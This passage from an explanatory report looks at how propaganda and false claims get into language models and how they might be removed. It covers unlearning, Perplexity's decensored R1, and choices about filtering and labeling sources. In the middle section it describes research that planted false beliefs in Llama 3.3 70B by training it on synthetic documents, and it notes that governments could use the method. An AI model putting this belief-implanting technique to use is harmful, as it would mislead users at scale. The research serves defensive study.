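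A searchable copy of the corpus would be more useful to outsiders than a summary. Altemir Marinas and colleagues store each page's web address with its text, so people can trace a passage to the site it came from. Indexing the 634-gigabyte German part of their corpus took about eight hours. A company might object that such an index would expose copyrighted text or trade secrets, but the company could answer queries about particular outlets without publishing the text.

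### Correcting a model after training

Whether full retraining is the only fix for harmful content in a model's weights, as DFRLab maintains, depends on what counts as a fix. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) distinguishes *model editing*, which changes particular facts in a trained model, from *machine unlearning*, which should make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain information. Successful unlearning has to meet three conditions:

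- The model no longer favors the old answer, even when the question is paraphrased.
- Its answers about other facts stay the same.
- Someone who questions the model can't tell that it ever learned the fact.

A developer who only wants correct answers mainly needs the first two, and further training can largely achieve them, as it did in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments with false capitals.

Further training can also change how a model uses a claim in other tasks. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by planting 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant model from Meta. One was that the golfer Dustin Johnson had turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022, which contradicted the model's training data. They compared three methods:

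- telling the model the claim in its instructions;
- altering selected weights with an editing technique called AlphaEdit;
- training the model further on 40,000 machine-written documents consistent with the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

AlphaEdit did poorly because the models often failed to apply a false claim to related questions. Instructions worked at first, but models often abandoned the claim when challenged. Further training usually produced lasting changes, and models that had learned a false baking temperature used it when writing code for a smart oven. Models trained this way generally kept their false claims when told that they had just learned something false, and through four rounds of debate with another model. Further training was less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity.

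The team planted falsehoods and did not try to remove them, so this is only indirect evidence about repair. But if 80,000 documents can replace a true account with a false one, a similar number should often be able to do the reverse. That is tiny compared with the billions of pages in a pretraining corpus. The developer would have to limit side effects. When the training data lacked the ordinary web pages and the special tag on each planted document, models tended to mention the claim in answers to unrelated questions. A developer working for a government could also use the method to teach a model that government's account.

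Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the AI search company trained further to remove Chinese government censorship. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 user prompts that had triggered censored answers. It tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 examples and reported that the model no longer avoided these subjects and kept its reasoning ability.

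This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from Perplexity's own tests. R1's refusals and stock answers may also be easier to remove than a false account learned in pretraining, because a model that refuses to discuss an event may still contain accurate information about it.

DFRLab's statement is therefore too strong if a fix means getting a model to answer accurately about a known claim, but more reasonable if it means removing every trace of that claim. *The Tokens Remember* concerns cases where old knowledge survives both editing and unlearning, and *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses the risks of incomplete removal and damage to unrelated abilities.

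Full retraining helps only if the developer can find the offending documents and their reworded copies. Further training on true documents doesn't require finding them, but someone still has to notice the false claim. Neither approach removes the answers that users have already posted online.

### Who decides what counts as propaganda

These filters and repairs all depend on someone's judgment about which account is right. In *Sad to see global research being torn apart because of political stance*, posted on the AI platform Hugging Face, Charleyxiao accused Perplexity of imposing "a Western-centric narrative" on R1. This is one user's complaint, but it is hard to dismiss because Perplexity hasn't said exactly where its replacement answers came from.

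Bergmanis and colleagues answer the objection by pointing to EU law. They describe removing banned domains as a legal obligation, "not a research decision or an editorial choice". This argument doesn't cover the topic filter, which they chose themselves, and it would work equally well for a Chinese or Russian developer who followed their own government's blocklist.

Leaving the decision to independent experts is better, but their categories can have surprising results. The State Media Monitor now labels the parent of Voice of America as state-controlled, so a developer who removed every outlet with that label from FineWeb would delete more English pages from the United States than from Russia.

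Deletion also removes information that a model needs. State outlets report interest rate decisions and record what officials said. A model trained without Karvenia's sabotage story couldn't explain where the story came from. If a live search then returned the story, the model would have no background knowledge to check it against.

Labeling avoids some of these problems. GDI argues that a chatbot may cite even a sanctioned or hostile state site if it names the source, puts the claim in context and debunks it where appropriate. Developers could apply the same idea to training by adding a line to each page stating who published it and who funds the publisher. The label "funded by the Russian government" is easier to verify than the label "propaganda", and people who disagree about the article can still accept it as accurate.

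Some evidence suggests that models would use such labels. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that models resolve conflicts in their training data partly by how often a claim appears and partly by how trustworthy its source seems. But developers can label a text only when they know where it came from, and state wording often turns up on unrelated sites.

Balancing means keeping state text but adding more from other sources, which soon run short. FineWeb has about 50 English pages from Russian state media for each one from Ukrainian state media. Tilde used no document more than 2.5 times, to limit memorization. Repeating the Ukrainian pages that often would leave a ratio of 20 to 1, and a developer would still have to discard 95% of the Russian pages to equalize the two.

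Equal amounts of text from rival governments don't guarantee accuracy either. In Li and colleagues' retrieval experiment, pooling the rival claimants' articles reduced models' agreement with Wikipedia. If Karvenia's dam burst because of skipped repairs, a model that gave equal weight to sabotage would be misleading. Independent reporting would be a better counterweight, but reliable newspapers are the most likely to block crawlers, so developers may have to pay for it.
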